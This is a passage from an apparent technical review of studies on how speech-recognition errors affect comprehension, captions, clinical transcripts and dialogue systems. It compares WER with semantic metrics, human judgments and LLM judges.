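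This makes it more plausible that the video protected participants in the meeting experiment. It is not a complete explanation, though, because extra listening should have left them less time to find decisions before the time limit. With only eight people, Stark and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect on the quality of the answers. In an earlier study with the same program, better transcripts were associated with better answers to factual questions (a correlation of 0.42). But each story in that study had only one transcript, so the stories that were harder to transcribe may also have had harder questions.

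### Searching recorded lectures

In *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts*, Munteanu, Penn and colleagues (2006) had 48 people each answer questions about recorded lectures under four conditions: a perfect transcript, a transcript with a WER of 25%, one with a WER of 45%, and no transcript. Performance fell linearly as WER rose, and so did people's opinion of the transcripts. The researchers judged transcripts with a WER of 45% unsatisfactory and those with a WER of 25% or less acceptable.

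A later paper, *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Lectures through Transformation-based Rules* (Munteanu, Penn and Zhu, 2009), describes a WER of 25% as the threshold at which transcripts significantly improved students' performance. Recognisers at the time had WERs of about 40% to 45% on real lectures, so this gave developers a target. But 25% was the lower of the two error rates in the experiment, so transcripts with a WER of 30% or 35% might also have helped. And if the effect is linear, there is no natural threshold, because each percentage point of reduction in WER improves performance by the same amount.

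Since one condition had no transcript, participants must have been able to find answers in the recording itself. Access to the recording therefore can't fully explain why WER had no effect on finding decisions in meetings. One possible reason for the difference is that the summaries in the meeting experiment directed people to promising parts of the video. In a lecture, people may have had to search the transcript for particular words to find the right passage, and a recogniser could have got those words wrong.

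The researchers also made their transcripts in different ways. Munteanu and colleagues developed a way to produce realistic transcripts with any desired WER, so a higher WER probably meant more errors of much the same kinds. Favre and colleagues used recognisers of different designs, which may have made different kinds of errors. WER could be a good measure of deterioration in one recogniser's output but a poor way to choose between two recognisers, though neither experiment tested this directly.

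### Listeners who hear the speech only once

People in a live video call cannot replay the sound. Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Automated Transcription Quality on Non-native Speakers' Comprehension*, simulated this situation with Chinese university students, who watched six short English clips and answered five questions about each. Two clips had no transcript, two had a perfect one and two had an automatic one. The text appeared as the speaker talked and disappeared before the questions. The students knew that their pay depended on how well they did.

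The main experiments tested two error rates, each with a different group of 24 students.

| WER of the automatic transcript | Compared with no transcript | Compared with a perfect transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Significantly better (p < 0.01) | Significantly worse (p < 0.05) |
| 20% | Slightly better (p = 0.078) | Significantly worse (p < 0.01) |

In a pilot with six students, a transcript with a WER of 35% was worse than none. Half of the students said it distracted them enough to interfere with their understanding. Someone browsing a recorded lecture can stop reading a bad transcript and play the audio, but a listener who tries to make sense of a wrong caption may miss the next sentence.

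Pan and colleagues concluded that transcripts for this purpose need a WER below 20%, and preferably 10% or less. However, the two experiments differed in more than WER, because the researchers got from 20% to 10% by adapting the recogniser to the subject matter of the clips. This probably corrected many topic words, which may have helped comprehension more than correcting the same number of articles such as "the" would have.

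The 10% result is the most relevant to current recognisers, whose WERs for clear English are mostly lower. Even at 10%, students understood significantly less than with a perfect transcript. In the tourist-information experiment, a WER of 32% did not reduce task completion, but those wizards could ask the user for missing information. An error rate that does not reduce task completion in a dialogue may therefore still be too high for captions.

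### A caption metric for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers

Some readers can't use the sound to check the text at all. In *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf*, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017) developed a metric for captions in a one-to-one business meeting with a hearing colleague. They started from research suggesting that many deaf readers look for the main content words and skip those they can predict. An error in a word that is hard to guess should therefore do more damage. Their metric, Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE), gives each error an impact:

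impact = 0.65 × U + 0.35 × D

U is how unpredictable the correct word is in its context. To calculate it, a program lists the 20 likeliest words for that position, based on word sequences in large collections of conversations and talks. If one candidate has nearly all the probability, U is close to 0, and if many words are about equally likely, U is close to 1. D is the distance in meaning between the correct word and the wrong one, calculated from word vectors. The score for a sentence is

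ACE = (largest impact of any error) / (log N − log n)

where N is the number of words in the reference transcript and n is the number of errors. Higher scores are worse. The researchers used the largest impact instead of the average because one serious error can spoil a whole sentence.

For the alarm request, the values of U and D in this table are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

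| Error | U | D | Impact | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an" for "the" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.09 |
| "fifty" for "fifteen" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Unlike a semantic similarity score, ACE can catch the wrong number, because nothing in the sentence tells the reader which number to expect.

The formula also has weaknesses. For a missing or added word, D is 0.05 times the number of letters, so leaving out "not" gets 0.15 and leaving out "information" gets 0.55, although leaving out "not" may reverse the meaning of the sentence. The score is also undefined when there are as many errors as words, because the denominator is then zero. That would be a problem for languages where recognisers have WERs around 100%.

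Kafle and Huenerfauth chose the weights of 0.65 and 0.35 because they best predicted how many people answered questions correctly in an earlier study. In that study, 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people read passages with recognition errors, and each question depended on one sentence with at most one error. This is a better basis for weights than the number of words people write down from memory, because it connects errors directly to what readers failed to understand.

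The test of the finished metric, however, relied on opinions. Another 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people saw 45 pairs of captions, with the correct text above them, and rated each caption on a ten-step scale from useless to useful. The captions in each pair had the same WER but very different ACE scores. People gave higher ratings to the captions with better ACE scores, with a median difference of 2.5 steps. The correlation with the ratings was 0.74 for ACE and 0.11 for WER.

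Because WER was equal within each pair, the preferences are good evidence that readers care about which words are wrong. The two correlations are not a fair comparison of the metrics. The researchers kept WER between 0.25 and 0.3 for all the captions, a range too narrow to show much correlation with anything, and they picked captions with especially high and low ACE scores. Real users also don't have the correct text in front of them, so they may trust a fluent but wrong caption that these participants could see was wrong.

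ACE did less well on live television captions. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) found only weak correlations between viewers' ratings and four metrics, including WER, ACE and a newer version of ACE.

### Scoring the importance of each word in a conversation

To improve their estimates of which words matter, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2018) produced *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts*. Two annotators scored more than 25,000 words and other tokens in transcripts of American telephone conversations. They rated each from 0 to 1 by how much harder the speaker's turn would be to understand without it. Omitting a word scored below 0.3 would have little effect on the message, while omitting one scored 0.6 or above would change it considerably.

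These scores depend on the sentence, unlike weights for parts of speech. A number can score high in a request for an alarm and low in a passing remark, and "not" can score differently from other function words.

The researchers measured agreement on about 3,100 tokens that both annotators had scored, using the concordance correlation:

ρc = 2ρs₁s₂ / ((m₁ − m₂)² + s₁² + s₂²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, m₁ and m₂ are the annotators' average scores, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. Suppose both annotators have a standard deviation of 0.3, but one always scores 0.2 higher than the other. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the concordance correlation is 0.18 / 0.22 = 0.82 because their average scores differ. The annotators' actual concordance correlation was 0.89. A neural network trained on the scores reached 0.84 against the human annotators, although it was less reliable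 for words of medium importance.

High agreement shows that two people had similar ideas about which words matter. Nobody tested whether readers understood less without those words. The definition also covers only missing words, but a wrong word can be worse because readers may not notice it. Scores of this kind would need a comprehension test, like the one used to set the weights in ACE, before anyone used them to choose a captioning system.

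### How far access to the sound explains the results

Most of these results fit the idea that readers depend less on a transcript when they can go back to the sound. In the news experiment, people spent more time listening and produced answers of similar quality. The Chinese students heard each clip only once and understood less even at a WER of 10%. Deaf readers cannot recover a word by listening, so if an unpredictable word is wrong, they may never learn what it was. The lecture experiment fits less well, because its participants had the recording and still did worse as WER rose.

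The studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them can only suggest an explanation. A direct test would give everyone the same transcripts and let a randomly chosen half play the audio. If the explanation is right, a higher WER should mostly slow people down in the group with audio and mostly reduce success in the group without it. Researchers would have to record both time and success, because if they measured only success, they could conclude that errors are harmless when people are working longer to get around them.

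Arroyo Chavez and colleagues cite a BBC study in which viewers who could hear the programme, and so needed the captions less, were much less tolerant of caption errors than viewers who could not hear it.

*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports a 75-participant study of whether non-professionals can correct a recogniser's captions in real time for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers. As with dictation, WER should be a fairly good guide to how well people do this job.

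Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, tested how subtitle errors affect viewers' opinion of a speaker. In their experiment, 207 Americans watched one-minute clips of talks with the sound on, one clip with correct subtitles and one with errors. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, the least accurate of seven services the researchers tried, with an average WER of 31%. Viewers rated how clearly the speaker talked and how knowledgeable he seemed. With the faulty subtitles, the average rating on a five-point scale fell from 3.88 to 3.43 for speakers with an American accent and from 3.98 to 3.48 for speakers with an Indian accent. Ratings of the content fell too. The researchers had used AI to give the same speakers both accents, and they found no sign that errors lowered ratings more for one accent than for the other. But recognisers make more errors with some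 accents, so speakers with those accents would probably get the lower ratings more often.

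## Studies that ask people to judge transcripts

A cheaper way to test a metric is to ask people to judge transcripts instead of performing a task. Participants usually see the reference transcript beside one or two automatic ones, and they either rate an automatic transcript or choose the better of the two. A metric is considered good if its scores agree with their judgments.

Human Perceived Accuracy, a metric for transcripts, matched people's judgments of voicemail transcripts better than WER did. Favre and colleagues object that nobody judges accuracy in real life, and they argue that such judgments are meaningless without ecological validity. Someone who gets a voicemail wants to know who called and what to do about it, and two transcripts that look unequally accurate may serve that purpose equally well.

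Judgments have advantages that task experiments lack. The meeting experiment took up to 75 minutes of each participant's time and produced about 300 scores from 98 people, whereas 143 volunteers made 7,150 choices for a French data set in about 15 minutes each. Judgments are also sensitive, since one wrong word can produce a clear preference when people compare two versions of a sentence side by side. In a longer task, differences between participants could easily hide the effect of that word. Once researchers publish the choices, anyone can test a new metric against them without recruiting participants.

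But none of this answers the objection that people may do equally well with the transcript they like less.

### Choosing between two transcripts

*Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) presents HATS-en, the largest open English data set of this kind. Four recognisers transcribed LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, and the researchers drew 1,000 comparisons at random, each with a reference transcript and two different automatic ones. The 119 annotators had to choose the automatic transcript that kept the meaning better, read more fluently and was easier to understand. They could not declare a tie, and they heard no audio.

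When people mark transcripts out of five, their idea of a "four" can drift during a session. Asking them to compare two transcripts avoids this problem, but a forced choice records a preference even when the annotator has none. When the two transcripts were close in quality, annotators slightly favoured whichever came first.

Annotators often disagreed. All of them chose the same transcript in 48.1% of comparisons, whereas random choices would have produced 25%. That chance figure implies three annotators per comparison. When they split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs of annotators agrees, so the average agreement between two annotators was

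0.481 + 0.519 / 3 = 0.654

Two people who guess agree half the time. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts this chance level and divides by the most that anyone could gain over it:

kappa = (0.654 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.31

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

The researchers tested the metrics only on the 481 unanimous comparisons. WER agreed with the annotators in 363 of them (75.5%) and CER in 415 (86.3%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. The best semantic metric was a version of SemDist, which measures the distance between vectors for whole sentences. Its advantage over CER was not significant (p = 0.243), even though the researchers had picked this version from many combinations of language models and settings because it did best on these same comparisons. They recommend reporting CER by default and a semantic metric as a second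 check.

This is weak evidence about dialogue. People reading books aloud don't hesitate, interrupt each other or trail off, and their sentences make sense without a reply. The sample also allowed pairs in which one transcript was perfect. Any sensible metric ranks a perfect transcript above one with errors, and such pairs were probably common because the recognisers had WERs between 3% and 8%.

### What the French original adds

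Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues (2023), in *HATS*, had designed the method for French radio and television. They used ten recognisers and chose 1,000 pairs of faulty transcripts that would be hard to decide between. At least seven people judged each pair. Seven people guessing would all agree less than 2% of the time, so chance unanimity was much rarer than in the English study. The judges were unanimous on 371 pairs, and kappa was 0.46.

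WER agreed with people on only 63% of those 371 pairs. Much of this poor result comes from ties, which the researchers counted as failures. The last column below excludes ties.

| Metric | Agreed with people | Tied | Disagreed | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 23% | 14% | 82% |
| CER | 77% | 17% | 6% | 93% |
| Phoneme error rate | 80% | 14% | 6% | 93% |
| Best version of SemDist | 90% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

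The phoneme error rate counts wrong speech sounds after a program has converted both texts into sounds. When one transcript had a better phoneme error rate or CER than the other, people nearly always preferred it too. The last column shows that CER's main weakness was how often it scored both transcripts the same. These tied pairs may have been harder, so the column doesn't show that CER is better than SemDist.

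The researchers deliberately included pairs of transcripts with equal WERs, which made ties more likely. In one example, the reference means "and they discover the spectators". One recogniser dropped "and", and another replaced "spectators" with "show". Each made one word error, so their WERs are equal, but the second error takes more character edits to correct.

Ties on single sentences also matter less than this test suggests, because developers compare recognisers over thousands of sentences, where an exact tie is unlikely. A metric that often ties on single sentences could still rank whole systems as people would, but this design does not test whether it does. The choice of recogniser can still depend on the metric. Of the two most accurate recognisers in HATS-en, one had the lower WER (3.10% against 3.28%) and the other the lower CER (0.97% against 1.26%). Sharma and colleagues do not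 report which one annotators preferred overall.

Showing people the reference transcript may favour CER. Someone who compares two lines of text with a third will notice how many letters differ, which is close to what CER measures. Bañeras Roux and colleagues suggest this and the many silent letters in French as reasons why CER did better than WER in their study, contrary to some earlier work. They propose repeating the experiment with audio in place of the written reference. That would still differ from reading captions or a voicemail transcript, where the reader has no reliable version to compare it with.

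### Number of errors or severity

In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026), a program scored transcripts from the French data set by the smallest number of corrections needed to bring SemDist below a threshold for an acceptable transcript. When people's choices were unanimous, SemDist alone agreed with them 88.8% of the time. The correction count agreed 67.9% of the time when the program corrected whole words and 79.4% when it corrected characters, even though the researchers had picked the thresholds that gave the best agreement.

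They conclude that people respond to the severity of errors rather than the number. This is plausible, but another explanation is that two short sentences will often have the same number of errors, because the counts are small whole numbers.

Correcting nouns, names and verbs improved SemDist much more than correcting conjunctions or pronouns. This result fits the usual view that content words matter more better than the weights from the recall experiment did, but it shows what the metric is sensitive to and is only indirect evidence of what people care about.

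### Marks on a scale

Rugayan, Salvi and Svendsen (2023), in *Perceptual and Task-Oriented Assessment of a Semantic Metric for ASR Evaluation*, asked 40 native speakers of Norwegian to rate 30 transcripts from 1 (incomprehensible) to 5 (perfectly comprehensible and the same in meaning as the reference). Participants saw the reference but heard no audio. The researchers' own metric, Aligned Semantic Distance, matches the transcript to the reference piece by piece and adds up the distances in meaning between the matched pieces.

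WER correlated with the marks at −0.604 and the semantic metric at −0.683, both negative because more errors mean lower marks. Using only the middle layers of the language model strengthened the semantic metric's correlation to −0.698. All 1,200 marks concern the same 30 transcripts from one recogniser, so a different 30 could well change the size of the gap between the metrics or even reverse it.

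WER does surprisingly well here, given its bad reputation. One likely reason is that the Norwegian transcripts had varied error rates, unlike the captions on which Kafle and Huenerfauth tested it. Developers can learn more from the study whose range of error rates is closer to that of the systems they are comparing.

### Judging harm to patients

Participants who are asked for a preference have to decide for themselves what matters. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two eye doctors the more specific question of whether an error would have changed their understanding of a patient's condition if they had only the transcript. The doctors labelled each error as having no impact, minimal clinical impact or significant clinical impact.

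The 298 patient utterances came from 21 real calls that an automated agent conducted after cataract surgery and 21 mock general practice consultations. The doctors gave the same label to 79% of the utterances, with a kappa of 0.54. Most disagreements were between no impact and minimal impact. The doctors then met and agreed on a final label for each case.

One patient, asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, reported something in the lips but said "Not throat", which the recogniser transcribed as "not so". The WER was only 12%, but the doctors considered the impact significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a dangerous allergic reaction. Another patient's "been feeling fine actually" became "it's sitting fine actually", a transcript with a WER of 33% and no clinical impact. All 28 metrics that the researchers tried gave the first transcript the better score. The researchers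 chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the overall results are a fairer test.

For those, they removed fillers such as "um", which left 278 utterances with errors. The table shows how much worse each metric's average score was for significant errors than for harmless ones. It also gives the absolute value of Kendall's tau, which is 0 if the metric's ranking of the utterances is unrelated to the doctors' labels and approaches 1 as the two agree.

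| Metric | Difference in average score | Kendall's tau (size) |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.148 | 0.207 |
| CER | 0.062 | 0.232 |
| BERTScore | 0.215 | 0.234 |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.309 | 0.323 |
| Best inference model | 0.508 | 0.422 |

BERTScore compares the meanings of individual words in context. The inference model estimates whether each version of the utterance implies the other, and it did about twice as well as WER. This makes sense for medical answers, since a transcript that drops a "not" no longer implies the original, even if nearly all the other words are correct.

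The sample makes these correlations look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary use. The researchers left out perfect transcripts, on which every metric would have been right, and deliberately added mock-consultation utterances with high error rates. On average, about half the words were wrong. Tau also cannot reach 1 because the doctors sorted 278 utterances into only three groups. Even so, a metric that separates harmless from dangerous errors this poorly is a bad basis for calling a recogniser safe.

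The researchers then built an LLM judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program repeatedly revised the judge's instructions, using 218 labelled examples to find mistakes and 30 more to choose between versions. The program penalised the judge most for calling a significant error harmless. On the remaining 50 cases, the judge matched the final labels 90% of the time (95% confidence interval: 82% to 96%). The doctors' first labels matched the final labels in 94% and 80% of cases.

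About 60% of the test cases had no clinical impact, so a judge that always gave that answer would have been right about 60% of the time, which makes an accuracy of 90% less impressive. Only about a dozen cases had significant clinical impact, too few to estimate how often the judge would miss a dangerous error. Both doctors were eye specialists, although more than half of the utterances came from general practice.

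Six of the ten researchers work for Ufonia, the company whose telephone agent conducted the real calls. Ufonia would benefit from an automatic way to show that its transcripts are safe. The researchers released the labels for the mock consultations but not the data from Ufonia's calls, so others can check only the mock-consultation half of the work.

### A metric built on consequences

Consequences can also be part of the metric itself. SITAR, whose three grades of error depend on what the error does to the situation, is a recent example. Between a mere change of expression and a change in the final outcome, Lu and colleagues place errors that change how the listener takes the remark but leave the intended outcome intact. The worst error in a transcript sets the base score β at 0, 1 or 2, with steps of a third for borderline cases. The other errors can add only a little:

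score = (β + Q / 3) / (7 / 3)

Q starts at 0 for a single error and rises towards 1 as errors accumulate. For n errors of the same grade,

Q = 1 − 0.681^(n − 1)

Seven harmless errors therefore score 0.13, while one error that changes the outcome scores 0.86. With WER, the seven harmless errors would count seven times as much as the one that changes the outcome. The next table applies the formula to the alarm request, assuming that "an" is harmless and "fifty" changes the outcome.

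| Recogniser's output | WER | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| set an alarm for fifteen minutes | 16.7% | 0 |
| set the alarm for fifty minutes | 16.7% | 0.857 |
| set an alarm for fifty minutes | 33.3% | 0.863 |

Most users would presumably want a voice assistant's recogniser scored this way. The formula needs a grade for every error, and Lu and colleagues used language models to provide them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded each error three times, and four agents running GPT-5.6 reviewed the grades. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict the resulting score directly from the two texts, so SITAR runs quickly and always gives the same score for the same pair.

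The small model separates middle-grade errors from errors that change the outcome less clearly than the formula is meant to. In tests on constructed transcripts with a single error, its median score was 0.51 for middle-grade errors and 0.68 for outcome-changing ones. Under the formula, every outcome-changing error should score at least 0.71.

Two doctoral students graded the errors in 330 transcripts, eleven versions of each of 30 sentences. SITAR ranked the versions in the same order as the final grades in 84% of comparisons. But the researchers had used SITAR's predictions to choose the 30 sentences from 35 candidates, and where the students disagreed, a language model's earlier prediction decided the grade. Agreement could be lower if the sentences were chosen without SITAR and people alone decided the grades.

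Using SITAR instead of word error rate (WER) can reverse a choice between recognisers. On LibriSpeech, the small version of Whisper had a WER of 4.0% and wav2vec2-large had 2.9%, but Whisper had the better SITAR score (0.105 against 0.134). Nobody has tested which of the two helps users more, so SITAR's grades are still informed guesses about the consequences of errors.

### Language models as judges of transcripts

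A developer can also ask a large language model directly which transcript is better, instead of using a small model. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* tested this on the French choices. On unanimous pairs, GPT-4.1 agreed with people 94% of the time and the open model Qwen3.5-35B 92%, compared with 90% for the best version of SemDist. On all 1,000 pairs, the figures were 79%, 78% and 73%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was right only half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

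An LLM judge can explain its verdict, and a developer can tell it what matters for a particular product. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, ask their judge whether the transcript preserves the speaker's intent in a usable form. *LASER* (Parulekar and Jyothi, 2025) gives the judge detailed descriptions of error types in Hindi so it does not penalise acceptable variations. Its scores correlated well with human scores, and the same instructions worked for Marathi, Kannada and Malayalam.

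Such instructions contain decisions that people may dispute. For example, the final prompt for the clinical judge classes a change from "two days" to "two weeks" as a minor error, but a doctor might disagree for some symptoms. Readers can at least see this rule in the prompt, whereas a sentence vector contains no rules they can read.

The verdicts also depend on which model acts as the judge. With the clinical prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average kappa of 0.79 over five runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.59 and GPT-5 had 0.46. The program had tuned the prompt for Gemini, which makes the comparison unfair to the other two models. Still, if a team replaces its judge with a newer model, its new scores may not be comparable with its old ones.

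Even a fixed judge can be inconsistent. On a general test of paired answers, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was reversed. LASER's judges sometimes treated the same slang spelling differently from run to run, especially in languages with little training data, where speech recognisers also tend to be least accurate.

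Jiang and colleagues run their judge several times and swap the order, which should reduce these problems. Taking a majority vote among different judges is less reliable than it seems. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority vote is still right only 90% of the time. *When the Judge Changes* found that mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt.

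*SAUCE* (2026), which scores summaries of faulty transcripts, warns that LLM judges tend to favour fluency over factual accuracy. In one of its checks, an LLM judge failed to give a summary full marks for faithfulness to facts taken from the same summary. A bias towards fluency would be a particular problem in speech recognition, because recognisers that contain a language model can produce fluent sentences with the wrong content, and the judge would score these too highly. Even a slight bias could make a small real improvement look like a loss.

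### What a judgment can stand in for

Preference is sometimes the outcome that matters. A broadcaster that wants viewers to be satisfied with its captions can reasonably ask them which captions they like, ideally without showing them the correct text. The experiment with faulty subtitles also showed that viewers think less of a speaker whose words the recogniser gets wrong, which matters even if they understand everything. For a voice assistant, preference is a poor substitute for task performance because the user may never see the transcript.

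Judgments of whether a transcript preserves meaning are closer to measuring comprehension, but showing participants the reference transcript distorts them. Participants may underestimate how much trouble a garbled word would cause because they can see the correct one. The reference also exposes fluent mistakes, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", that a real reader might miss. Participants can therefore judge whether the meaning changed, but not whether a reader without the reference would have recovered it or been misled.

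Expected harm depends on what the judge assumes will happen next. The eye doctors had to assume that nobody would correct the error. In a real call, the agent might clear up the answer about the throat with another question, as Skantze's operators sometimes did, so the doctors' labels may overstate the danger. They could also understate it if a program books the wrong appointment because of an error that a doctor would recognize.

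Judgments of transcripts sometimes agree with task performance, as in the lecture experiment by Munteanu and colleagues. However, those participants had used the transcripts before judging them, and the transcripts differed widely in quality. Nobody has shown such agreement for people who only compare two versions of a sentence.

Researchers could test this fairly easily with the published comparisons. They could take pairs of transcripts on which the judges all agreed, give each transcript to different readers without the reference, and ask a question that depends on the passage. If readers of the preferred version answer correctly more often, developers would have good reason to trust such preferences for output that people will read. Sharma and colleagues suggest studying the link with task performance in future work. Until then, judgments are most useful for choosing which metrics to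 test against task performance.

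## Observations of working dialogue systems

Researchers have also studied complete dialogue systems, in which a program reads the recogniser's transcript and answers the caller. They record the calls, transcribe them by hand and check whether calls with a higher WER fail more often. These studies provide the strongest evidence for WER. But the researchers did not control the error rates, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures the recogniser caused.

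### Eight systems for planning trips

In DARPA Communicator, a programme of the US military's research agency, eight groups built systems for planning trips by telephone. Paid users tested the systems in two rounds. In 2000, each person was meant to call every system once, and 81 people made 533 usable calls. In 2001, 290 people made just over 1,200 calls, and each person used the same system throughout. Both annotators and users judged whether each call had completed its task.

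| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Median WER | 24% | 17% |
| Drop in completion per 10 points of WER, judged by annotators | 9.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Drop in completion per 10 points of WER, reported by users | 8.4 points | 4.7 points |
| Squared correlation with WER, annotators | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Squared correlation with WER, users | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002), in *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data*, found that task completion fell roughly linearly as word error rate (WER) rose, even at high error rates. They had expected completion to collapse above some error rate. If the errors themselves caused the failures, a recogniser that cut WER from 25% to 15% would raise completion by about seven to nine percentage points.

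The squared correlations look poor beside these slopes, but a call either succeeds or fails, which limits how much any score can explain. Roughly three quarters of the 2001 calls succeeded. Suppose WER alone had set each call's chance of success, at the annotators' slope of 0.67 points per point of WER. WER had a standard deviation of 21.3 points, so the chances would have had one of 0.0067 × 21.3 = 0.143, and the squared correlation would have been

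0.143² / (0.75 × 0.25) = 0.11

This is the value in the table. A low correlation across single calls is therefore no proof that other factors matter.

In *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, Sanders and Le (2004) picked calls from eight dialogue systems so that each system had an average word error rate of about 21%. The systems still differed in task completion, mostly by more than chance would explain, and in how much users liked them. Sanders and Le suspect that some systems were better at understanding what users meant and at repairing misunderstandings.

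WER was much less closely related to satisfaction. Users rated from 1 to 5 whether they would like to use the system regularly. In 2001, the average rating stayed close to neutral for the 80% of calls with a WER up to about 35%, and fell only above that level. Sanders and Le suggest that callers with high error rates may be more tolerant because other people also find them hard to understand. If so, satisfaction ratings would understate how much errors harm these callers.

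### Why errors did less harm in 2001

The groups had about ten months between the two rounds to improve their systems. Sanders and colleagues believe the systems became better at completing tasks despite recognition errors. The data fit this explanation fairly well. For calls with a WER between 2% and 55%, completion as judged by annotators fell at nearly the same rate in both years, by 8.8 and 8.1 points per 10 points of WER. The difference between the years came mostly from calls with very high error rates, where better recovery could help most.

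However, the tests changed along with the systems. The 2001 users were frequent travellers, often with a real trip to plan, and they could learn the habits of one system over several months. They also received a bonus for completing an itinerary, according to Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002), in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*. AT&T staff judged the calls in 2000, but in 2001 the groups that had built the systems judged them with NIST, the US standards institute. More persistent users or more lenient annotators could also have made errors look less harmful.

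If better recovery was the main reason, WER became a weaker predictor because another part of the system had improved. A slope from 2001 would then be a poor guide to a system that uses a large language model to interpret the transcript.

### Keywords did not predict success any better

Sanders and Le found that a version of WER that gave keywords extra weight predicted neither task completion nor satisfaction better than plain WER on the 2000 calls. They tested it because a travel system needs cities, dates and airlines more than it needs articles, so errors in those words should matter most. Their explanation for the result is that users notice and correct a wrong city or date, and that the correction is more likely to work if the recogniser gets words right in general.

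This result is evidence against weighted WER, but the data could hardly have distinguished the two scores. Their squared correlation was 0.91, because calls with many keyword errors usually had many other errors too.

### PARADISE: predicting satisfaction from success and costs

A caller may get the right flight but hate the call. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to combine success with the trouble it took. The researcher lists the details that the caller and the system must exchange, such as the departure city and the time, and checks how many were right at the end of the call. Kappa (κ) then corrects this share for chance. The researcher also records costs, such as the number of utterances or repairs, and asks users how satisfied they were. The formula is

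Performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs, and N puts every measure on the same scale:

N(x) = (x − average of x) / (standard deviation of x)

A regression finds the weights α, w₁, w₂ and so on that best predict satisfaction.

The original example uses invented data for two train-timetable systems. System A confirms each detail with a separate question. System B slips the confirmation into its next question, as in "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?" The regression gives

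Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repair utterances)

System A gets more details right, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66 for system B, but its calls average 27 repair utterances against 10.1. The overall score gives repairs nearly twice the weight of success, so system B scores higher, at 0.44 against −0.44.

WER does not appear in this example. A recognition error that the caller corrects adds to the number of repairs, and one that nobody corrects lowers κ. When Walker and colleagues applied the method to the Communicator calls, they had both WER and a sentence error rate (the share of utterances with at least one error). Their final models contain only the sentence error rate.

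| Factor | Weight in 2000 | Weight in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Sentence recognition | 0.21 (accuracy) | −0.17 (errors) |
| Task duration | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of the system's turns | 0.14 (time) | 0.41 (words) |
| User and system speaking at once | | −0.15 |
| User's words per turn | | 0.04 |

The models account for 38% of the variation in satisfaction in 2000 and 27% in 2001. The weight for recognition is half the weight for task completion, but it understates how much recognition matters. Each weight estimates the effect of one factor with the others held constant, so the recognition weight leaves out any dissatisfaction that arises because recognition errors make calls fail or take longer.

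The weight for long system turns is probably misleading too. Sanders and Le point out that the systems normally read the whole itinerary back once the task was complete. Long turns were therefore partly a sign of success, and users may have been responding to getting their flights rather than to the length of the turns.

Walker and colleagues hoped that knowing the weights would let researchers stop collecting satisfaction ratings, but warned against applying the weights to other systems or tasks. The Communicator results support the warning. Task completion had the largest weight in 2000 and task duration in 2001, although most of the 2001 systems were updated versions of those from 2000.

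### A bus line with real callers

Let's Go, a telephone system from Carnegie Mellon University, served real bus riders. From March 2005, it answered calls to Pittsburgh's transit authority at night, when no operators were on duty. *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006) reports results from 586 transcribed calls from the first month. WER, averaged over the turns in each call, was 64.3%, far above the Communicator figures.

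Success again fell almost linearly as WER rose. The squared correlation was 0.97 for error rates above 10%, compared with 0.11 or 0.12 for Communicator. But Raux and colleagues plotted the success rate at each level of WER, which averages out variation between individual calls, so the underlying relationship could be equally strong in both studies.

For the Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010, several teams built systems for the same bus information line. Dialogue researchers first called the systems with set tasks, and three of the systems then answered real callers. Black, Burger and colleagues compared the results in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*.

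| System | WER, test callers | WER, real callers | Completion, test callers | Completion, real callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4% | 43.8% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 42.5% | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 35.7% | 74.6% | 71.9% |

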